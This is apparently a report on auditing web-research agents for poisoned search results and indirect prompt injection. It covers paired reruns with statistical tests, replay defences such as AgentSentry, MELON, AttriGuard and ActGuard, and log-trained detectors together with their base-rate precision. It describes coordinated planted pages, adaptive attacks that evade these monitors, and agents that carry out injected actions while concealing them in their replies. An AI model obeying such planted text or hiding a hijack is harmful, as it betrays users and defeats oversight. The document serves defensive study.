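The team used the clean answer to each question to look for effects short of a recommendation, which an auditor who records only the top recommendation would miss. They scored how far an answer moved towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the clean answer's score. When three pages cited one another but failed to win the recommendation, 15.0% of the answers still moved by at least 0.3. For the hidden text and false snippets, the share was 2.5% to 2.7%, and some of those shifts may be ordinary variation between two runs.

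### Rerunning the agent without the page

Both teams gave the agents saved search results, which keeps changes on the web from affecting the comparison. An auditor can do the same with the pages stored in the log. But an agent that hasn't read the suspicious page may make different follow-up queries, and the log has no results for those. The software used by Chen and colleagues sent queries that had no saved results to a live search engine. An auditor can do this too, but should save the new results and reuse them whenever another rerun makes the same query.

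The rerun has to start from a point before the agent first received the page, or the page's claim may remain in the agent's notes. The software also has to keep the page out of every later search and block copies at other addresses.

Simply deleting the page leaves the agent with less to read, which can matter. In Dong's tests, a bad page did more harm when the agent received fewer results, because it made up more of the evidence. It is usually better to put something in the page's place:

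- For a new page on an unknown site, the next result in the search engine's ranking.
- For a forum thread that someone edited, a saved copy from before the edit.
- For an otherwise useful page with an injection in it, the same page without the injected text.

The last two replacements give clearer results because they change only the suspicious text. If the agent stops recommending a purifier when a whole forum thread is removed, the cause might be the loss of an honest comment in that thread.

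Removing an honest page can change an answer too. If a laboratory test is the best evidence about a purifier, removing it should change the recommendation. The auditor can measure how often this happens by repeating the comparison with a few ordinary pages from the log, chosen from similar positions in the results. If removing those changes the answer about as often, the comparison doesn't distinguish the suspicious page from ordinary ones. A page can also mislead the agent even if nobody planted it. Dong and colleagues had a model classify 8,933 search results, and it labelled 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

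Before looking at the reruns, the auditor should write down which points to compare, since two reports can be similar overall and still differ in a sentence. For the purifier report, the list might contain the claim about the fire, the top recommendation, the products on the shortlist and the sources cited for each. The person or model marking the answers shouldn't know which ones came from runs with the suspicious page. Citations should be marked separately, because a claim can remain in the report after its source is removed. If the fire story is still there but now cites another site, the auditor has a second page to investigate.

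### Testing whether the difference is chance

A single rerun proves little, because the agent might have changed its recommendation anyway. Suppose the auditor starts 20 new runs of the purifier question. When a search is about to return the suspicious page, the software splits the run into two branches, one that receives the page and one that receives its replacement. Both branches share the same opening queries and notes, as in the false-criterion experiment.

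This invented table shows how many pairs recommended the purifier that the suspicious page promotes.

| | Without the page: recommended | Without the page: not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| With the page: recommended | 5 | 9 |
| With the page: not recommended | 1 | 5 |

The agent recommended the purifier in 14 of 20 branches with the page and 6 of 20 without it. Ten pairs had the same outcome in both branches, so they don't show which way the page pushes the answer. The exact McNemar test uses only the other ten. If the page had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs changing in one direction and c in the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

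p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b+c), with i running from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from b + c. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) Here b is 9 and c is 1, so

p = 2 · (1 + 10) / 1,024 ≈ 0.021.

A split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time by chance. For the eight one-way changes in the provenance-tagging test, the same formula gives 2/2⁸ ≈ 0.008, the value Luo and colleagues report.

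The test needs at least six changed pairs to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because five in the same direction give a p-value of about 0.06. Three reruns, the number Dong and colleagues used for each test, are enough to estimate an average rate over 300 questions but too few to reach a conclusion about a single question. An auditor who tests many pages also needs a stricter threshold. For ten suspicious pages tested separately, a common correction divides 0.05 by ten, and the test then needs at least nine changed pairs, all in the same direction.

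A paired test requires each run with the page to be matched to a specific run without it. If the auditor instead makes 20 complete runs with the page and 20 unrelated runs without it, the right choice is Fisher's exact test, which compares two independent groups. For 14 out of 20 against 6 out of 20, it gives p ≈ 0.026.

A small p value shows that the page influences the answer to this question. It isn't the probability that someone planted the page. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the auditor should report the two rates, here 70% and 30%, with the p value.

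### Pages that support each other

The comparison can fail when several planted pages make the same claim. If the auditor removes one, the agent reads the claim on another and gives the same answer, so the removed page looks harmless.

Experiments with Gemini 3 Flash suggest how large this problem is. Chen and colleagues found that the model recommended the attacker's product in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two separate pages that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source up to three times made little difference. Suppose those rates also apply to repeated runs of one question, and that the agent never recommends the product without the planted pages.

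| Planted pages removed, out of three | Recommendation rate afterwards | Chance that 20 pairs give p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | About 27% |
| All three | 0% | Over 99% |

The 27% is a best case, because the calculation assumes that removing a page never causes the agent to start recommending the product. An auditor who tested each of the three pages separately could easily clear them all.

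An attacker can also spread planted pages across the whole run. A single planted page often has less effect on an agent that keeps searching. According to Luo and colleagues, an attack called Breadcrumbing (Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding one controlled entry to the results of every query and coordinating the entries, which raises the success rate considerably. If the auditor cleaned up only the first search, the agent would still find the same story in the second.

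*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public demonstration of coordinated pages misleading chatbots. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices.

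Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, tests this systematically with 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands, with an average of five planted pages per brand. The team presents the same claim about each brand in three ways: as a bare assertion, as part of an ordinary-looking guide or review, and with apparent support from ratings, certificates and reports. Ten models each answered 120 shopping questions under every condition. When Claude Opus 4.8 saw the invented brand, it recommended it in 29.7% of runs with the bare assertion and 51.6% with the apparent support. Kimi-K3, however, was about equally vulnerable to both.

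With about five pages per brand, the auditor has to remove pages in groups. Each group should contain pages that probably have a common origin. Agreement alone isn't enough to group pages, because honest reviewers also agree about good products. Useful signs include domains registered in the same week, the same owner or author account, the same publication date, and unusual wording or technical details that appear nowhere else. *EcoGEO* (2026) studies coordinated pages built for search agents. These pages link to one another and keep a product's name, features and limitations consistent across different kinds of source. Links are easy to check, but an attacker can leave them out, and the three agreeing pages in Chen's experiment didn't refer to one another.

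If the answer changes after the auditor removes a group of pages, they can restore the pages one at a time to see which are enough to bring the claim back. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten pages have 1,024 subsets and each would need its own reruns. Removing a larger group also removes more evidence, so the auditor should compare the result with that of removing an equally large group of ordinary pages.

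If the answer stays the same, the group may have had no effect, or the auditor may have missed one of its pages. To help tell these apart, the auditor searches the new log for the disputed claim, adds to the group any further source that seems to share its origin, and repeats the comparison.

### Agents that check but rarely correct themselves

Telling the agent to be suspicious doesn't make this comparison unnecessary. Bi and colleagues tested a cautious prompt and searched the logs for runs in which the agent looked for independent information about the brand, then opened a page that it hadn't seen before and that wasn't part of the attack. About 2% of exposed runs included such a check with the standard prompt, compared with about 17% with the cautious prompt.

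| With the cautious prompt | Bare assertion | Ordinary-looking guide or review | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made an independent check | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| The final answer recommended the invented brand | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| The agent accepted the brand, checked it, then dropped it | 9 of 11 runs | 6 of 9 runs | 2 of 3 runs |

The agents checked equally often in all three conditions but recommended the brand more often when it had apparent support. They also seldom corrected a claim they had already accepted. The last row suggests that this was because they rarely found independent evidence after accepting the brand, whereas the abstract says that checking rarely leads to recovery. Agents that did find such evidence usually changed their minds, in 17 of 23 runs. For comparison, the paper's separate recovery scores cover 331 runs with the cautious prompt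 in which the agent had visibly accepted the claim. The 23 runs are too few to show whether apparent support makes correction harder.

The cautious prompt reduced recommendations for most models but made the answers slightly less useful for all ten. An auditor can use the same definition of a check when reading a log. A note that says "verified by several sources" is little evidence of a check if the agent never opened an independent page after accepting the claim. Some logs don't contain enough detail to apply this definition. The records for GPT-5.6 Sol contained tool calls and final answers but no text in between, so Bi and colleagues couldn't tell when that model had accepted a claim.

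### Answers that don't reveal the manipulation

The final answer often gives no sign that the agent's results included an unreliable page. In Dong's tests, a model graded how helpful each answer would seem to a user, not whether it was true. Agents with tool calling averaged 92.2 out of 100 when their results included the unreliable page and 91.4 when they didn't.

A sceptical reader may be better at spotting manipulated answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate the credibility of answers from 0 to 1 without knowing which ones an attack had affected. Answers that made the attacker's recommendation averaged 0.39, compared with 0.79 for answers that resisted. But the models that wrote the answers judged their own work poorly. On consumer technology questions, they gave their manipulated answers an average of 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answers 0.30. An auditor therefore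 shouldn't ask an agent whether its own report looks manipulated.

Hijacked tasks are harder to spot in the answer, because an agent can obey an injection and then describe only the work its user requested. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tests for this by instructing a judge to compare the final reply with both the user's task and the injection's goal. Concealment was also one of the main types of criterion in a public attack competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An attack met it only if the agent's response showed no awareness of the injection.

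The auditor has to read each answer alongside its log, including the answers from reruns. A planted page might make the agent send the school's budget to another site and then finish the purifier report as usual. The answers with and without the page would then recommend the same purifier for the same reasons, with nearly the same citations, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. The tool calls would differ, because only the run with the page would include a request to that site.

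## Replaying the agent's actions to find what caused them

When a log contains a strange request, an auditor can test what caused it without repeating the whole run. The auditor restores the agent's context as it stood just before the request, changes one part of it, and has the model choose its next action again. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a live defence, checking each action before the agent carries it out, but an auditor can also apply it to a stored log.

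### Four replays of one decision

AgentSentry runs whenever the agent has just received outside content and is about to act. It replays the decision with the user's request either kept or masked and the outside content either unchanged or cleaned.

To mask the request, the software replaces it with a fixed prompt, called a probe, which instructs the model to check whether any of the content is meant to direct the agent. If so, the model must quote that text and name the action it calls for. To clean the content, the software deletes the quoted text. All four replays use saved copies of the content, and the software never carries out the actions the model proposes in them.

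Suppose the purifier agent has just read a review page with a hidden instruction to open an unrelated casino site, and it now proposes to open that site. The replays might produce these results:

| | Page as the agent read it | Cleaned page |
|---|---|---|
| User's request kept | Opens the casino site | Searches for filter prices |
| User's request masked | Quotes the instruction and names opening the casino site as the action | Finds no instruction and names no action |

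The top row tests whether the action depends on the deleted text, with the user's request unchanged. It does, because the agent goes back to filter prices once the text is gone. The bottom row tests whether the software deleted the right text, since the probe should find nothing in a properly cleaned page.

The columns test whether the administrator's question caused the visit to the casino site. In the left column, the model's output includes the site even without the question, so the question isn't needed to explain the visit. In the right column, the page is clean, and the question doesn't lead to the site.

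If the agent had ignored the instruction and proposed the search for filter prices straight away, both cells in the top row would contain that search. The page would still contain an injection, but the comparison would show that it hadn't caused this action.

### From replays to an alarm

The software can repeat each replay K times and calculate the share that propose a given action a:

p(a) = (number of replays that propose a) / K.

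Two proposals count as the same action only if they use the same tools with the same arguments, ignoring details such as capitalization and spacing. Opening two different addresses therefore counts as two different actions.

Subtracting these shares gives a score for each comparison. The two most important scores come from the rows of the table:

S_L = p(a | request, original page) − p(a | request, cleaned page)

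S_M = p(a′ | probe, original page) − p(a′ | probe, cleaned page)

Here a is the action the agent is about to take, and a′ is the action named in response to the probe. If the agent opened the casino site in nine of ten replays with the original page and one of ten with the cleaned page, S_L would be 0.8. In the published tests, K was 1 and the model's settings were as close to deterministic as possible, so every share was 0 or 1. In the example, both scores are 1.

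AgentSentry raises an alarm if any of three rules applies. Under the local rule, S_L and S_M must both be above zero. The delayed rule covers an agent that carries out a planted instruction a few steps after reading it, if the action has an outside effect such as sending a message. The trend rule looks for a gradual change over the last three decisions:

R = ½ [max(0, −slope of S_U) + max(0, slope of S_M)],

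where S_U is the score for the left column of the table. The alarm threshold is 0.25. Over three points, the slope is half the difference between the last and the first, so a single jump in S_M from 0 to 1 is enough.

The trend rule can therefore fire on an instruction that has not affected the pending action. In one of the team's examples, a user asked for the best-rated hotels in Paris and London, and a planted review contained an instruction to recommend a different hotel. The undefended agent made all the right tool calls, then added the planted recommendation to its answer. AgentSentry raised an alarm right after the agent read the review, although the next action, looking up ratings in London, was the same with and without the planted text. An auditor should record which rule fired, because an alarm from the trend rule alone shows that the content probably contained an instruction,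 but not that the instruction caused the action.

### How well AgentSentry worked

The team tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Each model faced 949 attacks and 97 clean tasks. Without a defence, the average attack success rate over three kinds of injection was 26.2% for GPT-4o, 38.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 33.2% for Qwen3-Max. With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for each model's true attack success rate is 0% to 0.39%.

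The agents also completed more of their users' tasks under attack, because AgentSentry deletes the planted text and lets the agent continue. Task success rose from 50.4% to 74.1% for GPT-4o, from 40.2% to 71.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and from 57.7% to 82.5% for Qwen3-Max. AgentSentry intervened in two to five of the 97 clean tasks, depending on the model.

The extra replays raised the average time on clean tasks with Qwen3-Max from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and increased the number of tokens 2.5-fold. On attacked office tasks, they roughly doubled both time and tokens.

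Protection was weaker when the planted text took longer to have an effect. Of 96 attacks spread over 3 to 24 pieces of outside content, 11 succeeded (11.5%). The software also intervened in 9 of 96 matching clean tasks. Half of the attacks were meant to make the agent collect more information than the user had requested. Of those 48, 43 succeeded without the trend rule and 7 succeeded with it. The rule is therefore useful against a slow diversion, although it is poor evidence about a single action.

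None of these benchmark tasks is open-ended web research. The nearest evidence comes from a small study on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. In that study, AgentSentry raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and 2 of 60 clean ones. Both false alarms came from web workflows, one of the five kinds tested. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that web pages may be harder for AgentSentry than calendars and emails.

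### MELON, AttriGuard and ActGuard

Three related defences differ mainly in what they hold fixed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the masked-request method before AgentSentry. It keeps the outside content and replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. This masked run proceeds alongside the real one, and MELON raises an alarm if the real agent proposes a tool call similar to any that the masked run has produced so far. It checks all earlier masked calls because the masked run has no user task to do first and may reach the planted task sooner.

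On an earlier version of AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON lowered the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. Task success under attack also fell, from 69.1% to 58.8%, because MELON stops the run after an alarm. It flagged 9 of 97 clean tasks (9.3%) and roughly doubled the cost of model calls.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and the agent's past actions but weakens the outside content. A second model rewrites commands in that content as neutral descriptions, so "open this site" becomes a statement that the page mentions opening the site. A shadow agent, which runs the same model as the real agent but receives the rewritten content, then proposes next actions. The real action passes if the shadow agent proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the real action still fits the user's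 request.

Keeping the past actions fixed stops small differences in planning from building up until the two agents are doing unrelated things. The real agent keeps working from the original content because rewriting can lose details. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, task success under attack fell from 67.0% to 54.4% when the agent received only the rewritten version.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in tests of four standard injection types on 882 AgentDojo cases. Without it, attacks succeeded on average 16.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. Using AttriGuard raised task success under attack from 42.7% to 52.3% for Gemini and left it at about 48% for Llama. The average time per task nearly tripled, to 32 seconds for Gemini and 41 seconds for Llama.

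Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, don't use a second agent. At each step, their agent names one to three tools that it expects to use next. If it then chooses another tool, ActGuard looks for the passage responsible. It temporarily removes one relevant passage s at a time and calculates

Δ(s) = log [P(f) / P(f without s)] − log [P(g) / P(g without s)],

where f is the tool the agent chose and g is the most likely of the expected tools. (The full formula divides each logarithm by the length of the tool's name in tokens.) Suppose removing a passage lowers the probability of "send email" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "open page" from 0.3 to 0.8. Then Δ is about 1.79 + 0.98 = 2.77, which points strongly to that passage.

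If the tool was expected, ActGuard searches earlier content for the source of the tool's arguments, such as web addresses and email recipients. Whether or not the tool was expected, another model then checks the passages for injections. ActGuard deletes any that the model flags, and the agent chooses its action again.

The argument check matters most for research because a browsing agent mainly searches and opens pages. Opening the casino site uses an expected tool, so only the address is unusual. In a test on everyday tasks, removing the argument check raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5%. An unexpected tool is also weak evidence by itself, because the agent's predictions were right only about 59% to 72% of the time in clean runs, depending on the model.

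ActGuard lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 51.1% to 2.1% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and some legitimate instructions from third parties. Task success under attack rose from 35.4% to 47.5%, but time per task about doubled, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds.

ActGuard helps an auditor mainly by picking out the passage that probably caused the action. But it calculates the probabilities with a small local model, Llama 3.1 8B, because commercial agents may not expose theirs. A high score therefore shows that the passage would influence Llama, which is only indirect evidence that it influenced the agent under investigation.

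No published test compares all these methods directly. Zhang and colleagues did rerun MELON and AttriGuard on the same tasks as AgentSentry:

| Defence | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: user's task completed under attack | GPT-4o: clean tasks flagged | Qwen3-Max: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-Max: user's task completed under attack | Qwen3-Max: clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
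| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 33.2% | 57.7% | 0% |
| MELON | 0.95% | 30.3% | 23.7% | 1.7% | 41.1% | 14.4% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 25.8% | 7.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 82.5% | 4.1% |

Both older methods did worse here than in their own papers. The models and attacks differ, and He and colleagues had excluded attacks that only change the agent's text. A team that tests its own method against others may also tune its own more carefully. False-positive rates matter most to an auditor, and they can differ by a factor of more than ten between two replay methods with similar logic.

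### When an action has an honest cause in the page

All these methods rely on the assumption that the user's request explains an honest action and planted text explains a malicious one. This works well for the casino site or for sending the school's budget to a stranger, because answering the purifier question requires neither.

The assumption often fails in research tasks, because a good agent acts on what it reads. If an honest page mentions ozone and the agent then searches for ozone, deleting the passage would probably prevent that search. An auditor who deletes whole passages will therefore trace almost every follow-up query to a passage, and most of those passages will be legitimate. AgentSentry largely avoids this problem by deleting only instructions aimed at the agent. AttriGuard is designed to avoid it by keeping the facts and weakening the commands.

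Users sometimes ask an agent to follow instructions from a page. All nine of MELON's false alarms came from such tasks, including one to complete a to-do list stored on a website. An administrator who asks the agent to follow the school district's online purchasing guide could also trigger a false alarm.

A planted suggestion can also look like a normal part of the task. Attackers who can study a defence and keep adjusting their text have defeated earlier methods in this family, including MELON. In tests by He and colleagues, the success rate of attacks against MELON rose from 0% to 82%. The few attacks that got past AttriGuard in those tests all tried to make the agent visit a particular website. When the planted text presented the site as a source of further information, the shadow agent chose to visit it too. This is a serious weakness for an audit of a browsing agent, because visiting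 sites for more information is most of what the agent does.

### Actions that change by chance

He et al. saw occasional variation between runs even with settings meant to prevent it, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of their systems. As with the other checks, false alarms from such variation add up over a long run.

A single replay can mislead an auditor. Suppose an agent opens a certain site in 40% of replays, whether or not the suspect text is on the page. The auditor is examining the visit only because the log shows that it happened. If the auditor deletes the text and replays the decision once, there is a 60% chance that the agent won't open the site, which would wrongly suggest that the text caused the original visit.

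AgentSentry reduces this risk by reusing the original results when the probe finds nothing to delete. Chance can then affect the comparison only on pages where the probe did find something. An auditor isn't in a hurry, so they can replay both the original and cleaned versions repeatedly instead of relying on the single action in the log. If the agent opens the site in 8 of 20 replays with the original page and 2 of 20 with the cleaned one, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.065. That is suggestive, but the auditor would need more replays to rule out chance with confidence. Replaying one decision 40 times takes 40 model calls, whereas 40 complete runs would take thousands if each run has a hundred steps.

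### Content that gives no order

The methods work even less well when the planted page contains only a false claim. In a set of attacks designed to evade AgentSentry, 2 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent also worked with the defence. In both, the planted text stated a false recipient for a message as an ordinary fact. The probe found no instruction, the software deleted nothing, and both main scores were zero.

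The forum post about the purifier fire and the buying guide with the invented stability index would probably both produce the same zeros, even though the guide leads the agent to search for a meaningless measure. AttriGuard might also allow that search, because its rewriting preserves factual claims. ActGuard could trace the search term to the buying guide, but its judge checks for malicious instructions and would probably clear the passage.

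An auditor who suspects such a claim can delete it by hand and replay the decision to see whether the claim caused the search.

Comparing actions also misses attacks that affect only the answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed, and in 73% of them the agent had carried out the attack in its text without a suspicious tool call. AgentSentry compares text when the agent proposes no tool call, but it checks only for an exact match after minor tidying, so two legitimate reports with slightly different wording would count as different. To detect a changed recommendation, the auditor has to compare the claims in the final answers.

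### What a stored log can replay

An auditor can replay a single decision without the live web, because they only need to know which action the model would choose next. They often need the live web to predict what would have happened after that action.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Would the agent have opened the casino site without the planted instruction? | The stored context up to that step |
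| Which passage supplied the site's address? | The stored pages, search results and notes |
| What would the agent have done next instead? | The stored context, with the planted text removed |
| What would it have found there, and what would it have concluded? | Live searches and pages, unless the log already contains them |
| What was on the casino site? | A stored copy if the agent opened it; otherwise the live site, which may have changed |

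Replaying the agent's actions requires the original model version and a stored context that includes the agent's instructions, tool definitions and notes as well as the pages. The company that runs the agent may have all of these, but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

As in a full rerun, a planted instruction may survive in the agent's notes after the auditor cleans the page. The same problem arises when the auditor keeps past actions fixed, as AttriGuard does, because the agent's earlier reasoning may already contain the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is limited when attacker text remains outside the cleaned content. The auditor can clean the notes too, or replay from the step where the agent first read the page.

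If a question requires the live site, the auditor should visit it from an isolated computer where the agent can't reach any real accounts or documents. The auditor should also remove any private data from a logged URL before opening it.

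## Detectors trained on agent logs, and the problem of rare attacks

Replaying an agent's decisions is too slow for every run, so an operator with thousands of logs needs a faster way to decide which ones to investigate. One option is a detector trained on labeled logs. It reads a finished log, scores it and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The detector doesn't need access to the agent's model or any reruns.

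Some of these detectors make almost no mistakes on published tests. But those tests contain far more hijacked runs than an operator would normally see. When hijacked runs are rare, even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false.

### The logs that detectors learn from

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 logs for training and testing detectors. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all of them, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' responses. The logs cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In the web logs, the agent searches, reads pages and fills in forms, but the model invented the pages.

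The collection contains 4,000 ordinary clean logs and 5,536 in which the agent obeys a planted instruction. In another 1,500, the agent reads such an instruction and refuses it. The last 1,500 are harmless but look suspicious, such as one in which a colleague asks for a report to be sent to the company's own audit address. Each of the 71,024 steps is also labeled as benign, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as one where the agent resisted an injection.

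Some hijacks last until the end of the log. In others, the agent recovers after one or two bad steps, or carries out a single planted action later, among normal ones. These short hijacks are hard to find with simple features. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a basic statistical model with six features, including the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious keywords. It caught 88.0% of the full hijacks but only 8.2% of those with a recovery and 23.1% of the delayed ones.

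The harmless look-alikes also fooled the language model that the researchers used to check the collection. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500, often because their contents looked suspicious. When the researchers read a sample of 1,200 logs themselves, they judged 99.6% of the labels correct.

The same researchers then trained a detector called DriftNet (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). It turns the text of each step into an embedding and adds four features of the agent's action, such as whether it involves an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and organisations. A small neural network processes all the steps together to classify the run and label each step. On tasks that didn't appear in training, DriftNet had an F1 score of 0.983. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of alarms that are real. In 98.7% of attacked logs, DriftNet also identified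 the exact step where the injection entered.

The detector flagged 1.5% of ordinary clean logs and 2.9% of look-alikes. False alarms were most common on web tasks, at 3.9%, probably because legitimate browsing also involves outside addresses. A research agent opens outside addresses in nearly every run, so an auditor would learn very little from their presence.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) mainly used logs from agents that called working tools in five areas, one of which was web search. It had 605 clean logs and 3,797 in which the attacker had changed a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak compared detectors that read only metadata (the tool's name, a code computed from its inputs and the length of its response) with detectors that read embeddings of the inputs and responses.

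A detector that used only metadata had an AUROC of 0.640, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector that read the content reached 0.975. The metadata score rose to 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, because the detector could recognise a task by the tools used in it. The content scores may also be too high, because the clean logs came from eight models and the attacked ones from a single model, so a detector could partly have learned that model's style.

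| Detector | What it reads | Headline score | How test logs differ from training logs | Web content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature baseline on AgentDrift | Counts and keywords | F1 0.647 | Different logs, but the same tasks and mostly the same invented users | Simulated |
| DriftNet | All the text, plus four features of the agent's actions | F1 0.983 | Different tasks | Simulated |
| Zavrak's best detector | Tool inputs and responses | AUROC 0.975 | Different tasks | Web search in one of five areas |

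None of these tests resembles a long research run. AgentDrift's logs have 3 to 11 steps, while a research agent may open more than a hundred pages.

### From error rates to the share of real alarms

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate π, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F. Out of N runs, Nπ are manipulated, and the detector flags NπD of them. The other N(1 − π) runs are clean, and it flags N(1 − π)F of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives

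precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

Suppose one run in 10,000 is manipulated, and a detector flags 90% of manipulated runs and 1% of clean ones. In 10,000 runs, it raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, a precision of about 0.9% (0.9/100.9).

For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal:

F = πD / (1 − π) = 0.0001 · 0.9 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.009%.

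The detector would have to make about a hundred times fewer false alarms. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because precision would still be only about 1%.

DriftNet's F1 score comes from a test in which 45% of the logs recorded attacks. If only 1 run in 10,000 were attacked, about 1 alarm in 200 would be real, assuming the same error rates and the same proportion of clean runs that resemble attacks.

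No one knows the base rate for research agents. Injections are rare on the open web and most fail, but agents don't choose pages at random. An operator should therefore calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

A false-positive rate as low as 0.009% is also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n clean logs, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. An operator would need about 33,000 clean logs with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.009%.

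### Seven detectors on the same logs

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested seven detectors on AgentDrift and calculated how the detectors would perform if only 2% of runs were hijacked.

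Five of the detectors were trained on AgentDrift's training logs, including a rebuilt version of DriftNet, whose developers haven't released its code. The team set the threshold for each of these five to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. The other two use AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta, to have a language model judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. One runs on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

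The row for the rebuilt DriftNet includes precision and alarm figures calculated from its published error rates.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Attacks caught | Clean logs flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alarms per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten features, such as run length and response length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tools | The same features, plus how often the agent used each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
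| Tool sequence | The same features, plus the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | Embeddings of each step | 0.998 | 79.6% | 0.1% | About 94% | About 17 |
| Word frequencies | All the text except the agent's reasoning | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
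| AlignmentCheck, Claude | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one, despite its AUROC of 0.879. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

Precision also depends on the mix of clean runs. The detector that combines behaviour and tools flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean logs and 38.7% of harmless look-alikes. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were look-alikes. An operator whose users often research computer security should expect more false alarms than one whose users mostly compare household appliances.

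The two nearly perfect scores probably reflect how Llama wrote the logs. It wrote each kind of log from a different prompt, which left traces in the wording. For the word-frequency detector, the strongest sign that a log was not a hijack was the token "2026". The year has nothing to do with hijacking, but it appeared in 74.2% of ordinary clean training logs and only 4.6% of attacked ones.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had identified another possible shortcut. Most kinds of log had their own invented users, so a program that only recognised the user could classify 86.1% of test logs correctly, compared with 55.8% for always guessing "not attacked". But Abbasi and colleagues found no clear drop in performance when they kept all of each user's logs in either training or testing, so the wording seems to be the larger problem.

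The word-frequency detector's perfect precision is also uncertain. It flagged none of 825 clean logs, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were manipulated, only about 2% of the detector's alarms would be real.

### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

An agent's tools change over time, so the team tested how detectors handle tools that weren't in their training data by hiding more and more tool names in the test logs. With all names hidden, the AUROC of the tool-sequence detector fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The behaviour detector, which doesn't use tool names, kept its AUROC of 0.830. With about half the names hidden, the detector that combined behaviour and tools was no better than the one that used behaviour alone.

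The tool-sequence detector has a code for unknown tools, but that code never appeared in training, so the model hadn't learned how to handle it. When the team replaced 20% of the tool names in the training logs with the code, the false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. This fix is easy to make, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when they hid all the names.

A browsing agent mostly uses the same few tools, so unfamiliar tools may be less of a problem. But knowing which tools the agent used is also less informative, because both clean and manipulated research runs consist mainly of searches and page visits.

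A new kind of task can cause false alarms and missed attacks, even in a detector that reads tool names as ordinary text. When the team left web logs out of training, the rebuilt DriftNet flagged 10.6% of clean web logs, compared with 0.1% of clean logs in the standard test. When they left out banking logs, it caught only 34.5% of the banking attacks. An operator therefore has to check the threshold on their own agent's logs.

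Several detectors also relied on the length of the text a tool returns, which an attacker controls. When the team made the attacked responses longer, the tool-sequence detector's detection rate fell from 68.2% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still work on an agent.

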